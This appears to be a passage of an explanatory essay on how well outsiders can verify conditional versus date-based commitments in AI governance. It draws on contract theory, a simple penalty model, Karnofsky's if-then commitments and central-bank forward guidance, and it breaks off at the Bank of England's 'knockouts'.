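# Conditions or dates: how well outsiders can verify state-contingent and time-based commitments in AI governance

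## What a commitment contains, and what must be checked

In AI governance, a commitment is a promise about future conduct that an AI developer or a government makes to people who may rely on it. A company may promise to test a model before releasing it, to keep a model off the market, or to stop training one. Some promises take effect when a condition holds, for instance when a company's protections against misuse are too weak. Others are tied to dates. A conditional promise can take effect when circumstances call for it, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether the condition holds. Anyone can tell whether a date has arrived, though it may come too early or too late for the danger.

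Take a company that has just finished training a new model. It could announce "no deployment for six months", or it could announce "no deployment until safeguards are adequate". Deployment means putting the model into use, most obviously by selling access to it. Safeguards are the measures that keep it from doing harm, such as training it to turn down dangerous requests or protecting the computers that hold it against thieves. The six-month pledge is a time-based commitment: a promise whose action is due on a date or for a fixed period. The pledge about safeguards is a state-contingent commitment: a promise whose action is due when a stated condition holds. ("State" is the economists' word for how things stand in the world. It has nothing to do with governments.)

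Both pledges have the same six parts. The promisor makes the promise, and the audience is anyone who might rely on it, such as customers, a regulator, rival companies or the public. The trigger is the event or condition that makes the promised action due, and the performance is the action itself. The exit condition is the condition or date that ends the action. The penalty for breach is whatever the promisor loses by failing to perform, from a fine to a damaged reputation.

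| Part | "No deployment for six months" | "No deployment until safeguards are adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | The company | The company |
| Audience | Customers, regulators, rivals, the public | The same |
| Trigger | The day of the announcement | Safeguards are inadequate |
| Performance | Keeping the model out of use | Keeping the model out of use |
| Exit condition | A date six months later | Safeguards have become adequate |
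| Cost for breach | None stated | None stated |

In the conditional pledge, the same fact determines when the obligation starts and when it ends, so anyone verifying the pledge has to keep checking that fact for as long as the pledge lasts. The pledge also leaves open who decides whether the condition is met. If the text names nobody, the company decides. A pledge can also combine a condition with a fixed period, such as a promise to stop for ninety days if a test gives a bad result.

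### Why audiences doubt promises

A promise may be harder to keep when it falls due than it seemed when the promisor made it. A developer can easily pledge to hold back a model that is half trained, but keeping that pledge becomes hard once the model works, customers are waiting and a competitor is selling something similar. An audience that foresees this will discount the pledge from the start.

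Economists call the problem time inconsistency, and the standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. Announcing in advance that it won't pay changes little, because people can predict that it will want to once the houses are built.

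Kydland and Prescott make the point with two periods. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second, and the best plan takes that influence into account. Once the second period arrives, policy can no longer affect those earlier decisions, so a different policy looks best. The plan and the later choice agree only if the expected policy never affected the earlier decisions, or if those decisions made no difference to the outcome.

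A commitment can be broken without anyone being dishonest. *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), the Nobel Prize's summary of the work for general readers, describes a government that shares its citizens' aims and still breaks its promises. For example, it may pledge a tax cut for firms that invest, then withdraw the cut after they have invested.

A commitment is credible to the extent that its audience has good reason to expect the promisor to keep it when it falls due, even if doing so has become burdensome. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, mention two ways a government could make a promise of no flood relief credible. It could bind itself, for example by a constitutional amendment against such relief, or it could earn a reputation for following through. Either way, somebody has to notice when the promisor breaks the promise. Kydland and Prescott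 recommended rules that are "simple and easily understood, so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates".

That recommendation does not favour dates over conditions in every case. Buol and Vaughan distinguish a rule that prescribes the same course in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances, such as relief of up to 10 percent of a damaged property's pre-flood value. Both constrain the government in advance. In their banking example, supervisors who are free to decide may let a weak bank stay open to avoid the cost of closing it, and bankers who expect such leniency will run down their capital. A rule that forces supervisors to act whenever capital falls below 5 percent of assets removes the temptation. This commitment is state-contingent, and it works because the condition is a ratio that somebody can calculate.

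### Observable and verifiable

A fact is observable if the parties concerned can see it. It is verifiable if someone can show it to an outsider who is able to act on it, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor or the public. The distinction comes from contract theory, the economics of agreements, and Dimitri's *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* (2018) illustrates it with a bet on the weather. One person agrees to pay another a euro if it rains tomorrow, and to receive a euro if it snows. It rains, and the loser refuses to pay, though both know that it rained. A judge who spent the day indoors has to work it out from evidence such as wet streets, wet pedestrians and thunder, and on Dimitri's definition must also justify the verdict. The judge must also be able to dismiss a bad claim, such as that a humid day counts as rainy.

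Many conditions that matter more than rain leave fewer traces. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Both sides can see what the contract left out. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, observed that parties may be unable to describe the possible states of the world precisely enough for a court to verify later which one came about.

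"Adequate safeguards", like "pure coal", is a vague phrase. It doesn't specify whom the safeguards must stop or what kind of attack they must withstand. The power plant could at least burn the coal it received, but an AI company's customers and regulators may never see the tests on which the company bases its judgment. For them, the condition may not be observable, let alone verifiable.

Investors who want a share of a firm's profits have long faced a similar difficulty, because a manager who can divert the profits can also understate them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes the usual remedy, in which the manager promises a fixed payment whatever the profits are and puts up collateral that the investor can seize if the money doesn't arrive. The investor then doesn't need to know how the firm is doing. Contracts can still depend on the firm's performance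 where a reliable measure of it exists. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital deals, in which control of a start-up often passes to the investor if earnings or net worth fall below a level set in the contract.

The fixed payment is easy to check, but it can fall due at the wrong time, as one of Hart's numerical examples shows. A firm owes $80 today and has only $40 in cash, so it defaults. Its assets will earn $100 next period but would bring only $60 if sold now. Everyone would gain if the investor waited and took part of the $100, but the manager could keep all of it when the time came, so her promise to share is worthless. The investor therefore sells the assets, and $40 of value is lost.

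### Two checks

Holding a promisor to a commitment takes two separate checks. Did the trigger occur? And did the promisor do what it had promised?

Outsiders can check the trigger of a commitment such as "no deployment for six months" with a calendar, but they can't check performance that way. A public launch is hard to hide, but the company might let a few chosen customers use the model or use it on its own projects, and an outsider would need some form of access to find out. Even with a fixed date, people could disagree about whether such uses count as deployment, though better drafting could prevent this.

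"No deployment until safeguards are adequate" has all these problems of performance and adds the problem of checking whether the trigger has been met. Each problem also makes the other harder to solve. If the model goes on sale in the fourth month, anyone who follows the news knows that the company has breached the six-month pledge. The same sale breaches the conditional pledge only if the safeguards are inadequate, and outsiders who see the sale cannot tell whether they are. A model that stays off the market is just as hard to interpret, since the company may be keeping its word or may have found no buyers. If outsiders cannot tell a breach from a legitimate release, they cannot reliably punish breaches, so the company has less reason to avoid them.

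Outsiders usually have some evidence about whether a condition has been met, and two rates describe how good that evidence is. The hit rate is how often outsiders conclude that the trigger was met when it was, and the false-alarm rate is how often they conclude that it was met when it was not. A calendar date has a hit rate of almost 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of almost zero. For a condition like "inadequate safeguards", both rates could be almost anything, and outsiders who become quicker to suspect a breach will raise both unless their evidence improves. One remedy is a proxy trigger, a measurable quantity that stands in for the condition that matters, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. A proxy is easier to check, but it may not match the actual danger.

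### If-then commitments

The best-known state-contingent promises in AI are if-then commitments. These are rules, adopted by a developer or imposed by a regulator, that require stated safeguards if a model has a stated capability, or a halt until those safeguards exist. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define such policies and argue for them in public.

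Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that gave patient, interactive advice could put the knowledge within reach of anyone with an account. He therefore proposes a "tripwire", which most of the field calls a capability threshold, meaning the level of a model's ability that serves as the trigger. A model crosses it if its guidance could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

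Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy or even store the model until it can, so the end of this restriction is state-contingent too.

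Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same text as people who doubt such models will ever arrive. The doubters expect to have to do little more than some testing.

Testing is the hard part of verification. The decisive experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model, but nobody can run it. Researchers could substitute a harmless pathogen and set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat service, to learn where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. In 2024 the most common method was cheaper than any of these, and consisted of asking the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately easier than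 advising on a real weapon. A model that fails them is unlikely to be a capable adviser, but a model that passes may or may not be one, so the questions can help show that the trigger has not occurred but are poor evidence that it has.

Test results can be wrong in both directions. A model may do badly because the testers did not know how to draw out its best performance, and the danger then goes unnoticed. It may do well because it memorised similar problems during training, which produces a false alarm. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards fall due when tests suggest that the threshold is near. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives outsiders another judgment to check, which is how close to the threshold counts as near. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has the capability.

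Performance needs a separate check. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests a red team that tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves the safeguards only if it cannot. The team could come from outside the company. Security is harder to certify, because a single weak point can make otherwise strong protections ineffective.

By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out a developer's capability thresholds and safeguards for frontier models (the most capable of the day). Sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something similar. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that these frameworks had little outside oversight and that he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought the approach would eventually need qualified external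 auditors and regulation.

Later that year, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the companies' if-then commitments as often relatively vague, but defended them as first versions that the companies would improve through use. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. His defence has some force, since a company can hardly write a precise threshold for a danger that nobody has yet measured. But each revision gives the company a chance to move the threshold as a model approaches it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the change corrects a mistake or weakens the commitment.

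The primer also allows for an escape clause, which releases the promisor in stated circumstances. In Karnofsky's version, a developer may stop adhering to its commitment if some actor who is not adhering to it comes close to building more capable models. The rationale is that restraint by careful companies achieves little if careless ones overtake them. But the clause is itself state-contingent, and the facts that trigger it are inside a competitor's laboratory. The developer may have to guess at those facts, and its audience has even less information about them.

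## Why a promise tied to a hidden condition loses force

Outsiders cannot make up for poor evidence about a trigger by threatening a larger penalty. A larger penalty deters a developer that would otherwise ignore its trigger, but it also deters one that is entitled to continue. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates the extent of this problem.

### A developer, a trigger and a penalty

A developer has promised to pause work on a model if its safeguards are inadequate. The developer knows whether they are inadequate (the bad state) or adequate (the good state). It gains G by carrying on and nothing by pausing. Outsiders can see whether it has paused, but they cannot see the state. If it carries on, they examine whatever evidence they have and impose a penalty L (a fine, say, or lost business) if they conclude that it broke its promise. They conclude this with probability h, the hit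 rate, in the bad state and with probability f, the false-alarm rate, in the good state.

In the bad state, carrying on brings an expected penalty of h × L, so the developer pauses only if hL is at least G. In the good state the expected penalty is f × L, so the developer carries on only if fL is at most G. The promise works as intended only if both conditions hold, which means that the penalty must lie in this range:

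G/h ≤ L ≤ G/f

Suppose that G is 10. The range then depends entirely on the quality of the evidence.

| Evidence about the trigger | h | f | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | 1 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| Good evidence | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Good evidence, very suspicious outsiders | 0.95 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 20 |
| Poor evidence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 25 |
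| Worthless evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |

When a commitment is tied to a date, there are no false alarms, so outsiders can threaten as large a penalty as they like. When it is tied to a hidden condition and outsiders have good evidence about that condition, a wide range of penalties still works, including 20 and 90. With poor evidence, a penalty of 18 is too weak to make the developer pause in either state, while a penalty of 30 is so strong that the developer pauses in both.

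When h equals f, the range shrinks to a single point at which the developer is indifferent. Below that point the developer always carries on, and above it the developer always pauses. The promise still states a condition, but the developer's behaviour no longer depends on it, so the promise has become either "always pause" or "never pause".

A narrow range is dangerous because outsiders have to guess G, the value of carrying on, which the developer knows much better. With the poor evidence and a penalty of 22, the promise works only if G is between 8.8 and 11. With the good evidence and a penalty of 50, it works for any G between 5 and 40. G is also likely to rise as a model nears release, so a penalty that was large enough when the developer made the promise may be too small when the promise falls due.

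False alarms hurt honest developers too. With the poor evidence and a penalty of 22, a developer that rightly carries on expects to lose 8.8 of its gain of 10. A company that foresees this may prefer not to make the promise, or word it so loosely that nobody can accuse it of a breach.

In the model, outsiders can always see whether the developer pauses. If they instead detect continued development only half the time, the developer's expected penalty halves in both states, so with the good evidence the workable range moves from 12.5–100 to 25–200. The penalty has to double, but outsiders have as much room for error as before, because the highest workable penalty is still eight times the lowest. A larger penalty can therefore compensate for a poorly observed pause, at least until it exceeds everything the developer has to lose, but it can't compensate for poor evidence about the trigger.

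Several other assumptions make the promise look more effective than it is likely to be. The developer is assumed to know the state for certain, but real developers may be unsure whether their safeguards are adequate. Outsiders are assumed to impose the penalty whenever their evidence points to a breach, but in practice customers who need the product may not want to. And h and f are assumed to be fixed, but a developer that runs the tests and chooses what to publish can influence both. The assumption that the developer cares only about its gain and the penalty has the opposite effect, because a company whose managers want to avoid harm for its own sake would sometimes pause without any threat.

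### What the wrong default costs

If the evidence can't be used to tell whether the safeguards are adequate, the only options are to always pause or never pause. A fixed six-month pause is the first option, since it applies whether or not the safeguards are adequate. Which option is better depends on how likely the safeguards are to be inadequate, and on how bad it would be to pause unnecessarily or to fail to pause when needed.

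Suppose that society loses 100 from a missed pause and 20 from a needless one. If the bad state has probability p, the expected loss is 100p from never pausing and 20(1 − p) from always pausing. Always pausing has the lower expected loss when 20(1 − p) is less than 100p, or when p is greater than 1/6.

| Probability of the bad state | Always pause | Never pause | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|
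| 0.3 | 14 | 30 | Always pause |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 | Never pause |

A conditional promise that worked perfectly would avoid both mistakes, so it would save 14 when p is 0.3 and 10 when p is 0.1. The evidence that makes such a promise possible is worth at most those amounts to society. The saving is greatest, at about 16.7, when p is 1/6, where the two defaults are equally bad.

These numbers help explain why people who disagree about the danger can support the same if-then commitment. Someone who puts p at 0.3 would rather have a fixed pause than nothing, and someone who puts it at 0.1 would rather have nothing, but both would prefer a condition that worked. If outsiders cannot verify the condition, the commitment will in practice become either a fixed pause or nothing, and each of those is the second choice of only one of them.

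### When a court cannot see, and when nobody can

Economists reached similar conclusions about private contracts long before anyone applied them to AI. In the 1988 model by Moore and Hart, a buyer and a seller both spend money on their relationship before they trade, and later both learn what the goods are worth and what they cost to make. A court can see only whether they traded and what they paid, so the contract cannot tie the price to the goods' value or cost, and the two sides bargain again once they know both. Each expects the other to capture part of the benefit of its spending, so they generally invest too little. In this model, the buyer and seller have the same information, and only the court lacks it. The public usually knows less about an AI developer's safeguards than this buyer knows about the seller's goods.

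In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a case closer to the developer's. A firm knows how much its project has earned, but its investor can find out only through an audit, which costs money and is always accurate. Before the project starts, the two agree on which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

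Townsend proved that such a contract must meet two requirements to give the firm no reason to lie. Without an audit, the payment must be the same whatever the firm has earned. Otherwise, the firm would always claim the unaudited result with the smallest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed payment, or the firm would have no reason to ask for an audit. If the fixed payment is 40 and an audit costs 5, an audited firm must pay less than 35.

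The best contract of this kind looks like a bond. The firm pays a fixed amount when its earnings are high enough, and otherwise declares bankruptcy and opens its books. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, because the insurer investigates large losses and leaves small ones to the customer. Applied to AI commitments, this means that a promise can depend on the state only where somebody checks it. Where nobody checks, the promised action has to be constant, as it is under a fixed pause.

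Under this contract, every report of low earnings leads to an audit. Townsend also showed that a separate scheme, in which audits happen at random, can leave both sides better off. But his auditors never err, so h is 1 and f is 0 whenever they audit. An audit of an AI model's safeguards would be less accurate, so it would provide less value for the same cost.

### A central bank with a private forecast

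Monetary economists have studied a closer parallel, in which a government body makes a conditional promise to the whole public. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) examines a central bank that has information about the economy that the public lacks.

*Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) uses a slightly altered version of his model. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If inflation is higher than they expected, output rises for one period. The central bank wants output above its natural level, so it is tempted to create surprise inflation. It also has a private forecast of how much the demand for money will change. Its best policy is to let the money supply grow by the inflation target plus that forecast, because extra money that people want to hold does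 not push up prices.

Suppose the law requires the bank to follow this rule and announce its forecast. The inflation target is 2 percent and the true forecast is 1 percent, so the rule calls for money to grow by 3 percent. The bank would like output to be 2 percent above its natural level, and it cares equally about output and inflation. If people believed whatever it announced, Oh and Garfinkel's formula implies that it would claim a forecast of 2 percent and let money grow by 4 percent. Inflation would then be about 3 percent instead of the expected 2, and output would be about 1 percent above its natural level.

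Anyone can check that 4 percent is the target plus the announced forecast, so the bank appears to have kept its promise even though it lied about the forecast. People later learn how much the demand for money really changed, but this doesn't prove the bank lied, because an honest forecast could have been wrong by the same amount. People understand the bank's temptation to lie, so they stop believing its announcements and demand higher wages in advance. In this example, average inflation ends up 2 points above the target, and output is no higher than it would otherwise have been.

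A rule that ignores the forecast removes the problem. If the law fixes money growth at 2 percent, the public can check the bank's conduct without knowing anything about its information. The price is that the bank can no longer offset changes in money demand that it sees coming. Let A be the gap between the output that the bank wants and the natural level, w the weight it puts on inflation relative to output, and V the variance of its private forecast. The fixed rule beats full discretion when

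A²/w > (1 + w)V

With the numbers above, the fixed rule is better if V is below 2, which means the forecast typically moves by less than about 1.4 percentage points. The fixed rule suits a central bank that faces a strong temptation and has little private information. Discretion does better when the temptation is weak and the bank has a lot of private information, even though it leaves inflation too high on average.

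One compromise between the two is a multi-period target for money growth, which Garfinkel and Oh (1993) considered in *Strategic Discipline in Monetary Policy with Private Information*. It lets the bank respond to its forecast in one period and make up the difference in another. A shorter horizon eases the credibility problem but leaves the bank less able to stabilise the economy. In their earlier article, they found that a bank under a fixed rule can credibly say roughly where its forecast lies, for example in the upper or lower part of the possible range, because a false claim would move the public's expectations further than the bank wants. Such vague statements convey less than precise ones, but the public can believe them in cases where it would not believe a precise one.

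### Limiting the action and leaving the reasons alone

A fixed rule makes no use of the central bank's private information. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much of that information society should use. In their model, only the central bank learns each period how much inflation the economy would benefit from. The best arrangement there is a legal ceiling on inflation, below which the bank may choose any rate, regardless of its past reports.

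The ceiling works because the bank may be tempted to set inflation too high but never too low. Society therefore has to block only the high choices, and nobody has to examine the bank's reasons for any choice below the ceiling. When the bank's private information would justify inflation above the ceiling, the limit prevents it and the economy is worse off. Society accepts that loss because it cannot distinguish a real need for high inflation from a pretended one.

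In an example from Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), an earlier version of the paper, the amount of discretion depends on how strong the temptation is and how far the bank's private information can vary around its average of zero. Suppose the information ranges from −3 to 3. If there is no temptation, the bank should have complete freedom. As the temptation grows from 0 towards 3, the best ceiling leaves the bank less freedom. From 3 upwards, the bank should have none and should deliver a fixed rate of inflation.

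The result depends on restrictive assumptions: the law can enforce the ceiling, each period's information is independent of the last, and the probability distribution of that information satisfies a technical condition. If the technical condition fails, the best arrangement may depend on the bank's past reports. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*, used a different model of the economy and found that having no discretion does not persist in the long run.

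Public evidence about the state also changes which policy is best. If the public receives a rough signal about the state before the bank acts, the ceiling can depend on that signal. If the signal arrives afterwards, society may do better by making the bank's future treatment depend on it. Athey and colleagues report a study by Sleet (2001) in which the best policy ignored the bank's private information when the signal was noisy enough, and used both the signal and the private information when the signal was precise enough. This agrees with the simple model of a pause, where a conditional promise collapses as h approaches f.

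Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) found the same kind of rule in a problem of self-control. Someone making a savings plan knows that they will later be tempted to spend too much, but also that they will know more about their needs, such as whether they have an unexpected medical bill to pay. A strict commitment prevents useful spending as well as overspending. Under fairly general conditions, the best solution is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more.

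A developer is also tempted in only one direction, to pause too briefly. The equivalent of the savings rule is a minimum pause, such as six months, which the developer may extend if it finds further problems. Outsiders need only a calendar and a way to check that the work has stopped. The developer can still use its private knowledge, but only to pause for longer. This works because the length of a pause can vary. If the developer can only pause or carry on, any limit on the action removes all room for judgment, and the choice is again between "always" and "never".

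### Adding an escape clause with an audit

A minimum pause is wasteful when the safeguards are plainly adequate on the first day. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus flexibility with costly verification*, combined limits of this kind with Townsend's audits. In their model, one party delegates a spending decision to another that is better informed but wants to spend too much. The better-informed party can spend freely up to a threshold. To spend more, it must request an audit, and if the audit confirms an exceptional need, it receives the right amount for that need.

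One of their examples is a division manager asking headquarters for money, and the illustrative numbers in Halac and Yared (2016), multiplied by 100, show what the audit adds. The division's true need is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, and its manager always wants 12 more than that need. If headquarters cannot check the need, and the cost of a mistake rises with the square of its size, the best limit is 138. Now suppose that managers whose need is above 130 can prove it and receive exactly what they need. Headquarters can then lower the limit for everybody else to 118, because that limit no longer has to accommodate the exceptional cases.

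Halac and Yared proved that an arrangement of this form is best when audits cost little enough, though even then it is never worth auditing every case. When audits cost more, headquarters may do better by auditing only middling requests, but only if it sticks to decisions that look wasteful once it has the facts. If it cannot commit to such decisions, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever any auditing is worthwhile. They assume in their main analysis, as Townsend did, that an audit always finds the truth.

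Such clauses are common. Halac and Yared describe Germany's limit on government borrowing, which until 2010 allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then it has allowed them for natural disasters and for unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve each exception along with a plan to pay down the extra debt. The newer trigger is clearer, and parliament rather than the government judges whether it has been met. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar structure in World Trade Organization rules. Governments may set tariffs as they wish below an agreed maximum, but they must show that circumstances justify going above it.

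Under this design, a pause would have a fixed minimum length, and the developer could end it early only by submitting to an audit. The developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and if no audit took place, the pause would last until the set date. Karnofsky's escape clause, which releases a developer when a less careful rival is about to overtake it, lacks this protection if the developer alone decides whether the rival is close, because the developer has the strongest reason to claim the exception.

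### What reputation can and cannot do

Many promises are kept without a court or an auditor because the parties expect to deal with each other again. A buyer who sees that the coal is bad can buy elsewhere, even if he could never prove his complaint to a judge. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, a central bank without private information may keep its promise for a similar reason. Cheating would raise output once, but the bank would then suffer years of high expected inflation, so it does not cheat if it cares enough about the future.

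*Credible Forward Guidance* (Sunakawa and Nakata, 2018) examines the promise central banks sometimes make in a crisis to keep interest rates low after it ends. Once the crisis is over, a bank has a reason to break this promise, but it may keep it so that people will believe the bank in the next crisis. This incentive is weaker if crises are very rare or if people soon forgive a breach, and the bank can then credibly promise only a shorter period of low rates. In the model, the public can see whether there is a crisis, so reputation only has to deter the bank from openly breaking its promise, not from lying about whether there is a crisis.

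Oh and Garfinkel conclude that when the trigger is hidden, past conduct gives the public no basis for judging the bank's reputation. That goes too far if the bank makes many announcements. One inaccurate forecast proves little, but a bank that exaggerated by a percentage point every year would leave a long series of errors in the same direction. A developer's reports could show a similar pattern. If the bad state occurred 30 percent of the time, an honest developer would have about a 3 percent chance of finding its safeguards adequate ten times in a row, so outsiders would have good reason to suspect such a record. But the chance of two such findings in a row is 49 percent, and with AI models nobody knows the true rate. A developer might also release a disaster-prone model before outsiders had enough cases to compare.

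In the simple model of a pause, L can include reputation, since a developer that people stop trusting loses future business. This makes the penalty larger but does not by itself improve the evidence. Punishing on weak evidence also does harm even when nobody cheats. Athey and colleagues compare Sleet's arrangement to economists' account of price wars among firms that have agreed to keep prices high. Each firm can see that the market price has fallen but not whether a rival has secretly cut its price, so the firms punish each other with a price war after any large fall. The threat deters cheating, but sometimes a drop in demand sets off a price war and they all lose money when nobody has cheated.

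Another reply to the pessimistic results is that a contract can sometimes give people a reason to reveal what they know. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argued that parties who cannot describe future events in advance may still be able to write a fully effective contract if they can foresee the possible gains and losses. Once the state occurs, they report those gains and losses under rules that reward honesty. In a crude version, a buyer and a seller each report the state to a court, and both pay a fine if their reports differ. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying.

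The crude version is flawed because the two could agree on the same lie. More elaborate schemes let one party challenge the other's report and set the payments so that only a justified challenge is profitable. The parties must also be unable to cancel the fines afterwards, which both would want to do once their reports differ. Most importantly, such schemes need at least two people who know the state and whose interests differ. The people who know whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate may all work for the company that made the promise. The audience cannot check one report against another until someone independent has seen the same evidence.

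## What central banks learned from dates and thresholds

Central banks have made both kinds of commitment about a single decision, when to raise interest rates. Economists could use bond prices and surveys to measure how investors and professional forecasters responded to each kind. Several of the conditions were based on official statistics, so the record also shows what happens when outsiders can easily check a trigger.

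Forward guidance is a central bank's statement about the future course of its policy, usually its interest rate. A central bank normally helps a weak economy by cutting the short-term rate, which it controls. After the 2008 financial crisis, and again in the pandemic, many central banks had cut that rate almost to zero and had little room to go further. They could still use forward guidance to influence longer-term rates. The interest on a three-year loan depends largely on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be over those three years, so it falls if they come to believe that the short-term rate will stay low. But once the economy has recovered, the bank may want to raise rates earlier than it had indicated, a problem known as time inconsistency.

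The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* describes guidance tied to dates, guidance tied to economic conditions, and qualitative guidance, which gives only a general direction.

### Forecasts and promises

A statement that rates will stay low until 2013 could be a promise or a prediction. In *Communication of monetary policy in unconventional times*, Coenen, Ehrmann and colleagues (2017) call these "Odyssean" and "Delphic" guidance, terms they credit to the economist Jeffrey Campbell. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus tied to his mast, commits the bank to keeping rates low even if it would later prefer to raise them. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, is a forecast that leaves the bank free to change course. In their simulation of a severe slump, inflation and output stay much closer to where the bank wants them under Odyssean guidance.

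The choice of verb can determine whether a statement with a date reads as a commitment or a forecast. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada wrote that, depending on the outlook for inflation, it "commits to hold" its rate until the end of June 2010. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve wrote that it "currently anticipates" that conditions would justify very low rates "at least through mid-2013". Coenen and colleagues read the Canadian wording as a commitment and the American wording as closer to a forecast.

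Listeners can't always tell whether a central bank is promising low rates or only forecasting them. If a bank says it "expects" low rates, people may conclude that it knows something bad about the economy. Coenen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Campbell and others in which professional forecasters lowered their forecasts after the Federal Reserve gave guidance, the opposite of the intended effect. The ambiguity also makes it hard to hold the bank to account, because if rates go up early, outsiders can't tell whether the bank broke a promise or made a mistaken forecast.

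### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to thresholds

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the dates in its interest-rate guidance with conditions. It said it expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations remained "well anchored" (Federal Reserve, 2012). It described these thresholds as consistent with its earlier dates. In projections published at the time, 13 of the 19 policymakers thought the first increase should come in 2015. The dates and the thresholds would therefore give different results only if the economy departed from the forecast.

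Anyone could look up the unemployment rate. The other conditions were harder to check, because the announcement didn't specify whose projection of inflation counted or what "well anchored" meant. The Federal Reserve also reserved the right to consider other information.

The Federal Reserve dropped the unemployment threshold in 2014, as the rate came down. Coenen and colleagues explain that unemployment had fallen partly because an unexpectedly large number of people had left the labour force. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 8 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 8 percent. If two of them give up looking, it drops to 6 out of 98, or 6.1 percent, although nobody has found a job. The published rate was accurate, but it had become a poorer guide to the labour market weakness that the Federal Reserve cared about.

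A separate episode in 2013 suggests that people notice a date more than the condition attached to it. In May, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke said that the Fed might reduce its bond purchases "in the next few meetings" if the labour market was strong. Bond markets were turbulent for months. In September the Fed postponed the reduction, stopped mentioning timing and restated its conditions. Some commentators blamed poor communication, but Coenen and colleagues found that bond yields generally react more strongly to policy surprises at turning points, so some of the turbulence would probably have happened whatever words Bernanke had chosen.

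### The Bank of England picks a number

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) makes an unusually full case for choosing a condition over a date. In August 2013 the Bank said it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* put unemployment at 7.8 percent in the three months to May and estimated that reaching the threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs.

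The Bank decided against giving a date because almost any change in the economy would alter the right date, and people could not tell from a date how the Bank would respond to such a change. People might also not realise that the date depended on a forecast, and conclude that the Bank had broken its word if it changed the date.

Choosing the condition was harder. The output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce, comes closest to what the Bank wanted to know. But nobody can observe it, and estimates were especially uncertain at the time. Growth in national output is familiar to the public, but statisticians revise it heavily. Between 1993 and 2013, first estimates showed annual growth climbing above 3 percent on four occasions, and revisions removed two of these within six months. By 2013 the latest figures showed five such occasions, none of which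 had appeared in the first estimates, so an outsider relying on first estimates would have raised four false alarms and missed all five real cases. The Bank preferred unemployment because the figures move smoothly, seldom change much after publication and are widely understood.

The Bank promised to leave rates alone until the 7 percent threshold was reached, at which point it would only have to reconsider. It used "trigger" to mean a figure that would force it to raise rates immediately, and declined to set one because no single indicator summed up the economy.

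Three "knockouts" could end the promise earlier:

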